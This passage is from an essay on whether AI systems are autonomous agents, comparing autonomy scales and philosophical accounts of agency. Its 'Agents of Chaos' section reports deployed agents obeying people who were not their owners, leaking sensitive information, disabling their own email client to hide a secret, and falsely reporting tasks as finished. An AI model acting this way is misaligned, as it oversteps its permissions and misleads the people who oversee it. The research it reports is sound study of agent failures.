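A passenger could move the refund system from level 4 to level 5 by switching off the approval prompts. This would not make the model more capable, and it might send more bad claims. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator at level 2 and Voyager, a 2023 program that plays the video game *Minecraft*, at level 5. Operator could do far more on the web than Voyager, but it ranks lower because its users could take over at any time.

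Mitchell and colleagues instead rank systems by how much the model controls the flow of the program. At their second-highest level, a "multi-step agent", the model's output determines whether the program continues and what it does next, as in the eight-line loop that runs the refund system. At the highest level, the model also writes and runs new code beyond predefined constraints, though the scale doesn't measure whether that code works.

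Reuth Mirsky's scale, also from 2025, has six levels, from L0 (no autonomy) to L5 (full autonomy). According to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a system at L2 can carry out well-defined sub-tasks by itself. To reach L3, it must also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person before it gets stuck. Competence therefore affects an agent's level on this scale, but not on Feng and colleagues' scale. An agent that does every task badly while its owner only watches would be at level 5 on their scale but could be no higher than L2 on Mirsky's.

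### *Agents of Chaos*

Shapira, Mirsky and colleagues studied what goes wrong when agents run continuously among people. They deployed six agents using the open-source program OpenClaw, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit any of their own files, including the instructions that guided their behaviour. Twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks in early 2026, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

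The agents completed some difficult sequences. One set up an email service over several hours by researching providers, finding suitable tools and correcting its own mistaken assumptions. But the paper documents eleven failures, in which agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information or got into loops that consumed resources. One agent had to keep a secret that was in an email but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking whether the information was gone. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they hadn't.

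Shapira and colleagues place these agents at L2. The agents could send an email or run a command by themselves, but couldn't reliably tell when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. They often asked for help with what to do next, but evidently didn't ask often enough whether they should be doing it. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that runs the model every 30 minutes so that it can continue its work unprompted, but the agents rarely used this to pursue a goal. Even when told to act on their own, they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions.

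Franklin and Graesser required that an agent act over time, and they asked whether a payroll program would count as independent if it called itself on a certain day of the month. OpenClaw's heartbeat, a timer that regularly wakes a language model, does something similar. The agents' behaviour suggests that waking them regularly doesn't give them an agenda.

The study can't show how common these failures are, because the researchers were looking for them and needed only one example to establish that a failure was possible. They also document several attacks that failed, including one in which an agent refused to help fake an email's sender. Software faults often stopped scheduled tasks from running, which may partly explain the agents' lack of initiative, although the researchers still hadn't seen any initiative without explicit instructions after fixing their setup. Newer models might do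 better on all of this. The study does establish that an agent can complete many sub-tasks without recognising the limits of its competence, so completing them is poor evidence that it recognises those limits.

OpenClaw also shows that a level means little without its scale. *ASTELD* rates the program as high as level four of five for carrying complex goals through to the end, while Shapira and colleagues put their OpenClaw agents at L2 on a scale that runs to L5. The ratings are compatible because an agent can complete complex goals and still fail to detect when it should have stopped.

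### Six test cases

Some cases are clear enough to test the criterion against, and others show where it is vague:

| Case | Does it complete sequences of tasks unaided? | Is it an autonomous agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, if following a heating schedule counts | Franklin and Graesser say yes, most people would say no |
| Recorded mouse macro | Yes, until the screen changes | No |
| Chatbot | Only if separate requests make up a sequence | Doubtful |
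| Refund system | Usually | Disputed |
| Bacterium | Not in the ordinary sense of "task" | Barandiaran and Almendros say yes |
| New employee who keeps failing | No | Yes |

A thermostat with a timer warms the house before breakfast, lets it cool during the day and warms it again in the evening, and it does this efficiently for years without help. Anyone who finds it absurd to call the thermostat an autonomous agent has to name something other than reliability that it lacks.

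A macro, which records a person's clicks and keystrokes and replays them, is a clearer counterexample. If an airline's form never changed, a macro could send the same kind of claim forty times without an error, faster and more cheaply than a language model. It would then be the better agent by the criterion. But a macro senses nothing, so it would go on clicking if the form disappeared. Franklin and Graesser's definition excludes it for that reason. Their definition is therefore better than the criterion in this case, even though it counts the thermostat as an agent.

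A chatbot can translate a letter, then summarise it, then draft a reply. Whether this is a sequence of tasks or three separate ones depends on who chose the order. Usually the user did, and the chatbot waits between messages like the payroll program. If the model plans and orders the steps itself, it is doing what the refund system does. The criterion is unclear about whether the model must choose the order itself.

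The refund system meets the criterion when it works. Suppose it gets 80% of claims through, but then the airline redesigns its site and the rate drops to 10%. It seems odd that the system should stop being an agent when nothing in it has changed. Franklin and Graesser would accept something like this, since they hold that a system is an agent only relative to an environment. On their view, a robot whose only sensors are cameras isn't an agent in the dark. But the robot can't sense its environment in the dark, whereas the refund system can still read the new pages and try things on them, even though it succeeds less often.

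Biologists and philosophers widely accept a bacterium swimming towards sugar as a basic example of agency, according to Barandiaran and Almendros. The bacterium senses the concentration of sugar and adjusts how it swims, and the sugar helps keep it alive. Nobody assigned it this work, so if a "task" must be assigned, the "only if" version, which says that an agent must complete tasks, excludes the bacterium. Defining a "task" as any result that a process regularly reaches would include finding sugar, but it would also include a river reaching the sea.

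Suppose an employee who joined last month has got every expense claim wrong by misreading the policy, attaching the wrong receipts and missing a deadline. A language-model agent that completes a fifth of such claims would have a higher success rate, yet nobody doubts that she acts, or that she does so by herself. Calling her work a failure already assumes that she was trying to do something. She may also ask for training, argue that the policy makes no sense, or resign. A supporter of the task-completion criterion could reply that it was only ever meant for machines. The employee would then not be a counterexample, but the criterion couldn't help us decide whether a machine is an agent in the sense that she is.

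### Why people use the criterion anyway

The criterion is easy to test, unlike definitions that depend on intentions or inner motives, which nobody knows how to measure in a language model. It also suits engineers, who need to know before they install a system how much it can do unsupervised. Regulators may find the graded versions more useful. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the levels of Feng and colleagues and requires stricter controls at higher levels.

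For safety regulation, though, what a system can affect matters more than how often it succeeds. Several of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* did damage because they performed their tasks badly. A law that covered only systems that complete tasks efficiently could exempt an agent that disables its own email client. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore rate efficacy, or what a system can affect, separately. Their ratings would still apply to a system that kept failing at its tasks, provided it had the means to do harm.

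The criterion can also be applied without settling whether a language model has beliefs, since people who disagree about that can still agree that it filled in a form. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise don't require human-like mental states, and give the example of a robot that gets around a room without human-like beliefs about it. Mitchell and colleagues go further. They keep "agent" as a technical term but doubt that AI systems have agency in the philosophical sense, which usually involves acting for reasons.

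Calling software an "agent" is neutral only while people draw technical conclusions from the word. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, reviewed 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents and found both senses of the word in use. One of those papers distinguishes technical autonomy from decisional autonomy, because a system can run by itself and still only give advice. For example, a refund system might gather the documents and compare a cash refund with a voucher, then leave the choice to the passenger. It would have completed nearly all the steps without making any of the decisions she cares about. If the airline later argued that "the agent" had chosen the voucher, it would be using the word to settle who was responsible, when the passenger had accepted it as a description of software.

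### The assembly line

Success doesn't show where behaviour comes from. Barandiaran and Almendros mention a hospital patient whose goals are met through a nurse's actions, not the patient's own. Similarly, if an airline automatically refunded passengers for every cancelled flight, an agent that logged in, clicked around and reported success would have a perfect record without having contributed to any refund.

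Experiments can partly answer this question. If researchers change "refund" to "voucher" in the request and the agent then selects the voucher, the request guides its behaviour. If they remove the agent and the money still arrives, the agent wasn't needed. Tests like these can show that a goal operates in the system, which is all Franklin and Graesser require, but not whether the goal is the system's own in Luck and d'Inverno's sense, because a goal someone typed would guide the clicks just as well.

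Barandiaran and Almendros compare the internet to an assembly line, which implies that much of an agent's success is due to its surroundings. A welding robot in a car factory performs well because the line brings each car body to the same place at the same angle. The same robot would fail on a street full of parked cars. Barandiaran and Almendros add that factory automation always runs under human supervision and care, which production figures don't show. They use "associated milieu", a term from the French philosopher of technology Gilbert Simondon, for the surroundings a technical system depends on to operate. For the refund system, these include labelled fields, error messages and a working login, along with the people who maintain them.

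Depending on an environment that other people built doesn't by itself disqualify something from being an agent, because people depend on their surroundings too. The employee relies on forms, calendars and colleagues. In a country where she couldn't read the signs, she might not manage to claim a refund either, but nobody would conclude that she had never been an agent.

But the comparison still matters when judging how much a success proves. Researchers could test this by moving the buttons, removing the error messages or putting the refund page behind an unfamiliar menu. A macro would fail at once. A person would probably look around, phone the airline, or decide that the money wasn't worth the trouble. Language-model agents fall somewhere in between. They can often find a button that has moved, but one agent in the benchmark audit by Dong and colleagues clicked the same useless link 27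 times. The less an agent's success rate drops after such changes, the less it can have depended on the original layout. Even coping with every change would show only that the agent could pursue the goal flexibly.

### Repairing the criterion

A better criterion would be how a system pursues a goal, with success treated as evidence. The system would have to detect the results of its actions and adjust to them, which rules out a macro. It would also have to choose at least some of its next steps, which rules out a chatbot that only answers one request after another. Testers would need to vary the environment and check results independently, since agents sometimes report success when they have failed. They would also have to record any human help and distinguish corrections from answers that only the user could have given.

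An agent's response to failure would also count as evidence. After a rejected claim, it might find the missing date, try another route, or tell the passenger that it can't continue. Any of these is better evidence that it is pursuing a goal than completing an easy form without trouble. Stopping for good reason should count in an agent's favour, as it does on Mirsky's scale, even though it lowers the number of tasks completed without help. The employee would then qualify despite her record, since she responds to her mistakes. The bacterium would also qualify, and we wouldn't have to say that it has a task.

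Making a program unpredictable wouldn't make it an autonomous agent. Sanchis treats a program as autonomous with regard to one of its functions if it chooses between ways of carrying it out, and he includes a random component that can override the reasoned choice. He argues that without this component, the program would be following orders. But a language model normally picks its tokens partly at random already, and a macro that sometimes skipped a step at random would still be a macro and would work less well.

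The thermostat would still pass, though barely. It senses one quantity, can respond in only one way, and can't try anything else if the boiler breaks. On a graded account, it therefore ranks near the bottom of the scale, well below the refund system. That ranking seems reasonable for an engineer who wants to know how much a system can handle by itself.

The repaired criterion describes independent operation much better than a count of completed tasks does, but it still allows the goal to come from any source. The employee can ask whether the expense claim is worth doing at all, and stop caring about it if she decides it isn't. A system could pass every test described here without having anything that corresponds to this ability.

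## How does performing tasks automatically differ from having goals of one's own?

A refund agent can pursue the passenger's goal through error messages and redesigned pages, yet it may make no difference to the agent whether the money arrives. Barandiaran and Almendros see this indifference as a large part of what separates an automaton from an agent. They rely on an earlier definition of agency, which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde developed with bacteria and robots in mind. *Defining Agency* (2009) takes an enactive view, on which minds and agency arise from the activity of living or otherwise self-sustaining systems in their environments. On this account, a goal is a system's own when it arises from what the system has to do to keep itself going.

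### Three conditions for agency

Existing definitions of an agent generally describe a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to certain goals or norms. Most of them take for granted that there is a distinct system, that the system itself is acting, and that the goals belong to it. Barandiaran and colleagues make each of these assumptions a condition for being an agent.

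One proposed condition for agency is individuality, which means that a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings without relying on an observer. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them, and most robots are units in much the same way. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A living body avoids this regress because it produces its own boundary.

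Normativity requires that results count as success or failure for the system itself. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they serve no goal of hers, so people don't call them her actions.

The remaining condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be the source of what it does. This is harder to define than it sounds. It can't mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and still flies where it is going. Nor can statistics about what causes what settle the matter, since a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move almost identically after the first split second. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define the condition by modulation, meaning that the agent changes some of the conditions under which it and its environment affect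 each other:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S, E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S, E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

Here $S$ is the agent's state, $E$ is the environment's state, and $Q$ is the set of conditions on their interaction. The equations for $S$ and $E$ are symmetrical, since each state affects the other. The asymmetry comes from the equation for $p$, a subset of the conditions that the agent's own state can change during some period $T$. When the diver's leg muscles push her off the rock, they change her situation from standing on solid ground to falling through air. The dive is still her action, even though gravity causes the fall.

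Barandiaran and colleagues admit that whether a change alters a condition or merely a variable often depends on how the modeller chooses to describe the system.

They test the conditions on five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Serves a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis that happens to benefit it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
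| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each verdict applies to a single interaction. The kitten is not an agent in being warmed, but it could be one a minute later when it pounces on a leaf.

### The bacterium

A bacterium has to rebuild itself constantly. Its chemical reactions produce the molecules that keep those reactions going and the membrane that holds everything together. The reactions would soon stop without the membrane, and the membrane would decay if they stopped. The bacterium is therefore an individual whether or not anyone observes it.

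Some things are good for a cell and others are bad for it because the cell can break down. Sugar supplies its chemical reactions, for example, while certain poisons damage its membrane. These values follow from how the cell is organised and what it needs, so nobody has to assign them.

The bacterium swims by rotating its flagella, which are thread-like tails. It senses whether the concentration of sugar rises or falls as it moves, but not where it is. It tends to keep going when the concentration is rising and to change direction sooner when the concentration is falling. On average this takes it to places with more sugar. The sugar feeds the reactions, including those that power the swimming.

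Under the general definition, which leaves out the chemistry, an agent is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network must also alter its exchanges with the environment in a way that helps maintain some of its processes. None of these terms presupposes an agent, so the definition isn't circular.

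The table specifies a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. This matters because if a cell swam just as readily towards a sweetener it couldn't digest, its swimming mechanism would be working regardless of what the cell needed, rather like a reflex. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent acts as a whole and that no isolated internal mechanism drives it, but they leave the status of reflexes open.

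On this account, a living organism that has to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings is an agent, but an agent doesn't have to be alive. The processes in the network could be patterns of brain activity or social habits. The definition doesn't exclude machines on the basis of what they are made of.

### From metabolism to habits

Few human goals have much to do with staying alive, and some work against it. A hunger striker refuses food to keep a commitment, which would be a malfunction if all norms came from metabolism.

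Barandiaran and Almendros therefore apply the same pattern to behaviour. A habit persists because a person exercises it, so someone who walks to work every day is more likely to walk tomorrow. Her habits also support one another, since getting up early leaves time for the walk, and the walk helps her sleep. Together they form a network that sustains itself through activity, much as a cell does, and a person's identity consists largely of this network. Their example is writing their own paper. One of them identifies as a philosopher and wants to make a good contribution to the debate about GPT, so he struggles to get the sentences right. He judges each sentence against the plan for the paper, and the plan matters to him because of the kind of person he is trying to remain.

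This definition accommodates the hunger striker, who damages her body to preserve her commitments, because it requires an agent's behaviour to maintain only some of the agent's processes. Barandiaran's later *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy.

The extension also helps explain how upbringing could differ from a language model's training. For Barandiaran and colleagues, a social norm can start outside a person and become hers once she has internalised it, acts on it, and is affected by whether she succeeds. Whether the norm is hers depends on how it works in her now, not on where it came from. For example, a child who learns honesty from her parents may later lose a friend, or her self-respect, by lying.

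But the evidence for a self-sustaining network is much weaker for habits than for cells. Biologists can identify the reactions in a cell and show what happens when one stops, but nobody has a comparable map of a person's habits. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues themselves called this level of autonomy almost unexplored.

### Applying the conditions to language models

Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard even to say what the system is in ChatGPT's case. It could be the text passing through the network, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it computes. For the refund agent, the system could also include the harness, the stored notes and the browser. The passenger may call all this "my agent", but she is grouping the parts for her own convenience, as with the desk and the lamp.

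None of these parts produces the others. The file that contains the model's weights doesn't decay if nobody runs it, and engineers keep the servers working. The kitten also depends on its mother, but its body turns her milk into new tissue, and nothing comparable happens in a data centre.

On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that the system's goals come from outside. Engineers choose the rewards and the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. In ordinary use, the system doesn't compute a loss. A refund agent that fails repeatedly is no more likely to break down than one that succeeds.

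As further evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models never "realize" a mistake without being prompted, though they can often identify errors in their own output when asked. This description of their behaviour is out of date, since agents now often respond to failed tests and error messages without anyone asking them to. But the argument still holds for the question of whose standard the error violates. The refund agent detects that the form is incomplete by the standard of the passenger's request, and it loses nothing if the claim is rejected.

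The result for interactional asymmetry is less clear. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a language model as reactive, because a prompt sets it rolling towards an output like a ball down a slope. But they concede that the model's output feeds back into its input, and that extensions such as the agent loop strengthen this effect. A model in such a loop can partly escape its reactive nature by "rewriting the landscape" through which it rolls. When the refund agent opens the "Manage booking" page, it changes what it will receive next and therefore what it can do next, which looks much like the modulation in the equations.

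The concession should probably go further. A computer-use agent clicks, receives a new screenshot and uses it to choose its next click, yet they write that models which process images still lack the feedback loop in which an agent's actions produce new sensations that shape its later actions. They could answer that the agent isn't exploring an environment that matters to it, but that objection is about norms, which their normativity condition already covers. It also matters little that a prompt starts the process. People often act in response to outside events too, such as a ringing phone, and a timer can wake an agent every half hour without anyone typing.

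So the negative conclusion depends mainly on individuality and normativity. Better harnesses can make a system more clearly the source of its behaviour, but on this account they can't make up for the system having nothing at stake.

### Operation, task and action

A passenger and her agent can both fill in the same form, and ordinary language has only one set of verbs for what they do. Barandiaran and Almendros propose separate terms:

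| | Machine | Either | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Operation | Task | Action |
| What it works towards | End state | Goal | Purpose |
| What it is | Automaton | Performer | Agent |
| How it works | Automatically | Performantly | Autonomously |

An operation is a sequence of events that someone outside it can interpret as leading to an end state. A dishwasher's cycle, for example, counts as cleaning because people want clean plates. The agent who performs an action defines what that action is. If the passenger fills in the form to see whether the airline's website works, she is testing the website, even if a refund arrives by accident. A "task" is anything that a machine can carry out as an operation and a person can carry out as an action.

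The terms in the middle column let people compare performance without first agreeing about agency. OSWorld 2.0 measures tasks, so a score of 44% means the same thing whether or not the reader believes that the system acts. But using these terms doesn't establish that a language model belongs in the left-hand column. Only the three conditions can establish that, and someone who rejects them can accept the word "task" and still say that the model performs actions.

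### Structured by purposes without having any

Barandiaran and Almendros use two further terms to explain why a language model's output looks purposeful even if the model has no purposes. The output is purpose-structured because the model learned from texts that people wrote for reasons. A letter of complaint, for example, usually describes what happened, requests a remedy, and sets a deadline. A model that has processed many such letters can reproduce the pattern without wanting compensation. The output is also purpose-bounded because later training keeps it within the range that people can interpret and find acceptable, so the model will rarely switch to an unrelated subject halfway through a complaint.

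Neither property makes the behaviour purposeful. In their view, a purpose must guide the behaviour throughout, and the agent must care about reaching the goal. They compare the difference to the one philosophers draw between intrinsic and derived meaning. The words "buy milk" on a shopping list are about milk because the person who wrote them wanted some. A language model's output derives its meaning from texts whose meaning was already derived from their writers. When a reasoning model writes out a plan and follows it, its later output takes its structure from text the model itself produced, which adds another step of derivation.

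This explanation works best for a model that has only learned to continue and polish text. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a coding agent learns to test its repairs partly because testing has led to rewarded results, not only because programmers have written about it. Barandiaran and Almendros do include trained reasoning among the sources of purpose-structure. But once the results of past behaviour have shaped a system's procedures, it is harder to say that the system only reproduces the form of other people's purposes. They can still claim that the system has no concern for the outcome, but that claim again depends on the normativity condition.

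### The practised driver

People also do many things automatically. A learner driver has to think about the clutch, the mirror and the gear lever, but an experienced driver can change gear while holding a conversation. In a standard account that goes back to the psychologist Paul Fitts in the 1960s, skill develops through a cognitive stage, an associative stage and finally an "autonomous" stage. "Autonomous" here is closest to the engineers' meaning, independence of operation, except that the skill is now independent of the driver's own attention. If running without deliberation makes a machine an automaton, it might seem to make the experienced driver one too.

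On the enactive account, a driver who changes gear without thinking still acts autonomously, because autonomy doesn't require deliberation. A bacterium doesn't deliberate either. Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish "automatic" from "autonomous" by where the norms come from, which doesn't depend on whether the driver is paying attention. Her gear changes are her own because they belong to the network of habits and plans that makes her who she is. She drives to work because she has a job she means to keep, and each drive helps maintain the habit.

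A language model's dispositions have no such history in ordinary use. Its weights do not change as it works, so processing ten thousand refund claims does not make the next one easier or more likely. But this contrast depends on how developers deploy the model. A system that kept learning from its own work would have something more like habits, although an outside reward might still determine which ones it kept.

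Suppose the driver sets out for the supermarket on a Saturday and finds herself on the road to the office. That turn belongs to the same network as her weekday commute and strengthens the same habit, so if belonging to the network makes an act her own, this one is hers too. That seems partly right, since she would say "I took the wrong turning", and nobody would say anything similar about a tremor. But driving to the office wasn't her goal that day. The account explains why the mistake was hers better than it explains why the supermarket trip counts as what she really wanted.

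A smoker who wants to quit presents a similar difficulty. Her smoking is as self-sustaining as any habit, and it may be connected to her breaks, her friends and the way she handles stress. Most people would say that the wish to quit expresses her own goals better than the habit does, but the idea of a self-sustaining network gives no reason to favour the wish. The account would need another rule to decide which parts of the network count as the person's own goals, and this brings back the problem of authenticity.

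The gear change also looks rather like the work of an isolated mechanism, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent is not driven by isolated mechanisms. The best reply is that the rest of the person can still affect it. The driver brakes if a child steps into the road, and her attention returns if the gearbox makes a strange noise. By contrast, a doctor's hammer makes her knee jerk whatever else is going on in her life. On this reading, a skilled movement is hers because she can still correct it in light of everything else she cares about.

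This is a good reason, but a version of it applies to machines. A refund agent also stops if it receives a message that the passenger has changed her mind. Being open to correction doesn't alone separate the driver from the machine, so to exclude the refund agent, the enactive account has to add that the driver cares about the child and that nothing matters to the refund agent in this way. With that addition, the account can consistently call the driver an agent and the machine an automaton.

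### A Kantian argument

Kant compared living things with watches in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). In a watch, one wheel moves another but doesn't produce it, and a watch can't replace a missing part or make other watches. A tree produces its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. Kant wrote that a machine has only the power to move, while an organism also has the power to form itself.

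A Kantian can argue from this that a language model doesn't act. Acting requires an intention, and an intention requires a goal of one's own. Only a being that organises and maintains itself has such goals, beginning with its own survival, whereas a mechanism's goals belong to whoever made it or uses it. A language model is a mechanism, so it has no intentions. Strictly, it can't speak either, because promising, asking and warning are intentional acts.

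One test for intentions is whether a wrong result could be anything other than a malfunction. If a clerk sends a passenger a voucher when she asked for money, he may have misread the form, or he may have done it on purpose to save the airline money. If a simple form-filling program does the same, people will look for a bug. The Kantian claims that a language model's wrong results are also always malfunctions. Whether that is true is partly an empirical question, and researchers have run experiments to test whether models ever deliberately work against their instructions.

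The argument's weakest step is generalizing from watches to all mechanisms. A watchmaker decides what every wheel is for, but the parts of a neural network take on different functions as training adjusts the weights, without anyone deciding what each part will do. Researchers often have to investigate a finished model to find out what these functions are. In this one respect a trained network resembles an organism more than a watch. It still doesn't maintain or repair itself, so a Kantian can classify it as a machine. But then the argument depends almost entirely on self-maintenance, and the Kantian still has to show why something that can't repair itself couldn't intend anything.

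### Bodies, conversations and stakes

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reach a similar conclusion by examining language. They argue that language models do not use language as people do, and compare the models to aeroplanes, which are a triumph of engineering but from which we learn little about how hummingbirds fly. In their view, language is something people do together, and written text records only part of it. They argue that language models lack three features of this activity: embodiment, participation and precariousness.

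Embodiment gives people something to talk about and a reason to talk. When two people misunderstand each other, they can point, pull a face or go and look at what they're talking about. A model that exchanges text with a user shares none of this with her. Birhane and McGann compare the exchange to a video game that endlessly generates new landscape as the player walks, but has no further detail to show when the player examines an object closely.

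Participation means that speakers build a conversation together and repair it as they go. Birhane and McGann cite a finding that people ask for clarification about once every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation, and observe that language models rarely do. They also show an exchange from April 2023 in which ChatGPT answers each prompt without following the thread of the discussion. Such evidence ages quickly, and newer agents can ask a user for missing information. Language models may still participate much less than people do, but a fault in a 2023 chatbot doesn't prove that they can't participate.

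In enactive theory, precariousness is the tendency of a self-producing system to fall apart unless it keeps acting. Birhane and McGann distinguish it from precarity, a person's vulnerability to injustice, exploitation or injury in social life, though they think the two overlap. Even in small talk, people risk embarrassing themselves or offending a neighbour, whereas ChatGPT risks nothing when it generates a reply.

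Birhane and McGann's best illustration is "algospeak". Social media companies use software to suppress posts that contain certain words, so users have invented substitutes, such as "unalive" for "dead" and "accountants" for "sex workers". They invented them because they urgently wanted to keep talking about suicide, sex work and other subjects that mattered to them, and other users understood because they shared the same concerns. Birhane and McGann accept that a language model could use such words if a prompt introduced them, but doubt that it would invent them to keep a conversation going. Unlike most of their argument, their next claim is a prediction that researchers can check. If models were under any such pressure, they argue, we would probably already see them steering conversations towards what they "want" to discuss.

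### Where the arguments meet

All three arguments share the premise that a goal is a system's own only if something is at stake for that system. They also share the premise that, at least in the basic case, something is at stake because the system has to keep itself going, and that a designer or user can't create that stake merely by giving the system a target. If these premises are right, a language model has no goals of its own, however well it performs, because it doesn't maintain itself.

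These three arguments are related, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they were independent. Barandiaran and colleagues trace their tradition back to Kant's account of living things. Birhane and McGann base their view of language largely on later work by Di Paolo, who co-wrote the 2009 definition, and McGann had discussed that definition's three conditions in *Situated Agency* (2014). Anyone who rejects the link between goals and self-maintenance, as functionalists do, has a reason to reject all three arguments.

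Linking goals to self-maintenance explains how a result can be bad for a bacterium itself, without supposing that the bacterium has thoughts. But the link is less convincing for people. A novelist whose body no longer needed food and couldn't be harmed would presumably still want to finish her book. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that her identity as a novelist is at stake. But then almost any lasting aim would count as self-maintenance, since giving it up would change who she is, and it becomes less clear why a machine with lasting aims couldn't have goals of its own.

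A different imaginary case separates the three arguments. Suppose a refund agent earns a fee for each successful claim and uses the money to rent the server it runs on. If the fees stop, the server company switches it off, so when its balance is low it looks for more claims. Birhane and McGann could still object that it has no body and takes no real part in human life, and a Kantian could object that it doesn't grow or repair its own parts. Barandiaran and colleagues would find it harder to exclude, because running the model brings in the fees, the fees pay for the server, the server runs the model, and each would stop without the others. They might reply that the agent watches its balance only because somebody told it to. But a bacterium swims towards sugar only because evolution shaped it that way, and they still count it as an agent.

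## What are the grounds for calling them agents all the same?

On the enactive account, a refund agent comes closest to having goals of its own when its fees pay for the server it runs on. On most other accounts, agency depends instead on what a system's internal states do, on whether describing it as having goals predicts its behaviour, or on what it can learn and change. An ordinary refund agent would qualify as an agent on several of these accounts, at least to some degree.

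### Functionalism

Functionalists define a mental state by the role it plays. A belief that it will rain is whatever state a weather forecast tends to produce in a person and that makes her, if she wants to stay dry, take an umbrella. It doesn't matter what the state consists of physically. For the refund agent, the argument goes like this:

1. To have a goal or a belief is to have an internal state with the right causes and effects.
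2. The refund agent has such states. The passenger's request makes it search the mailbox, fill in the form and stop when a confirmation appears. The email it has read makes it enter one booking reference and not another.
3. Anything that does things because of its goals and beliefs is an agent.
4. The refund agent is therefore an agent.

Barandiaran and Almendros reject the conclusion but accept much of the argument for it. They agree that language models can make the umbrella inference and that the models' internal states approximate the world reasonably well. It doesn't matter that a model can't see the rain, because a person who reads the forecast hasn't seen it either. They object to the definition in the first premise, which they think doesn't distinguish an autonomous agent from a machine that processes information.

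The best-known attack on that definition is John Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. He sends out sensible replies without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that playing the right role isn't enough for understanding. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies similar reasoning to responsibility. It argues that a model's outputs have only derived meaning, that the model doesn't own them as commitments, and that picking tokens at random isn't making a choice.

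Barandiaran and Almendros themselves supply part of the functionalist's reply. If the man in the room multiplied two five-digit numbers every ten seconds, forty hours a week, he would need around 500 million years to summarise one short essay the way GPT-3 does. They doubt that intuitions about a man with a rule book still hold at that scale. They also point out that a person, described neuron by neuron, is a collection of "dumb" probabilistic processes, so "a model only samples tokens" is a weak objection. A functionalist can agree that randomness doesn't produce choice, since the states that matter are the ones that made some tokens more likely than others.

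The second premise is easier to challenge. A person who wants her money back might phone the airline, complain to a friend, resent the delay and feel relieved when the money arrives. The corresponding state in the refund agent plays only a small part of that role, for a few minutes. Functionalism doesn't specify how much of the role a state must play to count as a want, so the argument better supports calling the system partly an agent than calling it an agent without qualification.

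### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett avoided the question of what goes on inside. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do: from its physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have if it is rational. He called the last the intentional stance. People playing against a chess computer, for example, assume that it wants to win and prepare for the moves a sensible opponent would make, rather than studying its circuits. On Dennett's view, if this predicts the computer's behavior reliably and extensively, the computer has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

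The stance works fairly well on the refund agent. The code of the agent loop contains nothing about vouchers, so reading it won't help the passenger guess what will happen when the airline offers one. But if she assumes that the agent wants a refund to the card and thinks the claim hasn't gone through yet, she can predict that it will probably decline the voucher and look for a confirmation number.

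Thermostats are the usual counterexample, because one can say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted that description, but the intentional stance adds almost nothing in this case, because anyone who knows the thermostat's design can predict its behaviour just as well without it. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, raised a more serious objection at a Montreal symposium in May 2026. She argued that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that behaving like an agent is no evidence of having whatever makes agency possible. Facal (2026) summarises the symposium in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*.

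A defender of Dennett would answer that predicting behaviour across thousands of unfamiliar web pages takes more than a surface resemblance. That seems right, but it makes the verdict depend on how accurate the predictions are. One agent in the benchmark audit clicked the same useless link 27 times, which somebody who wanted search results would not have done. For those minutes the intentional stance predicted badly, and a cruder rule ("it tends to repeat what is already in its history") would have predicted better. By Dennett's test, then, current systems are better candidates for agency on two-minute tasks than on two-hour ones, and they become better candidates as they improve.

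The stance also supports fewer attributions than people tend to base on it. Barandiaran and Almendros worry that treating a chatbot as though it had human capacities leads people to credit it with commitment, trust, responsibility and empathy. Each attribution needs its own record of successful predictions, so correctly predicting that the agent will decline a voucher doesn't show that it would keep a promise.

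### Agency without intelligence, or the reverse

In 2023 the philosopher Luciano Floridi described systems like ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence". As Barandiaran and Almendros reconstruct his reasoning, everything that exists can count as informational, some informational things are agents, and they are agents because they perform actions independently. An agent therefore needs a capability and the autonomy to exercise it without outside control. On this account, a language model has both, so it can be an agent without understanding anything.

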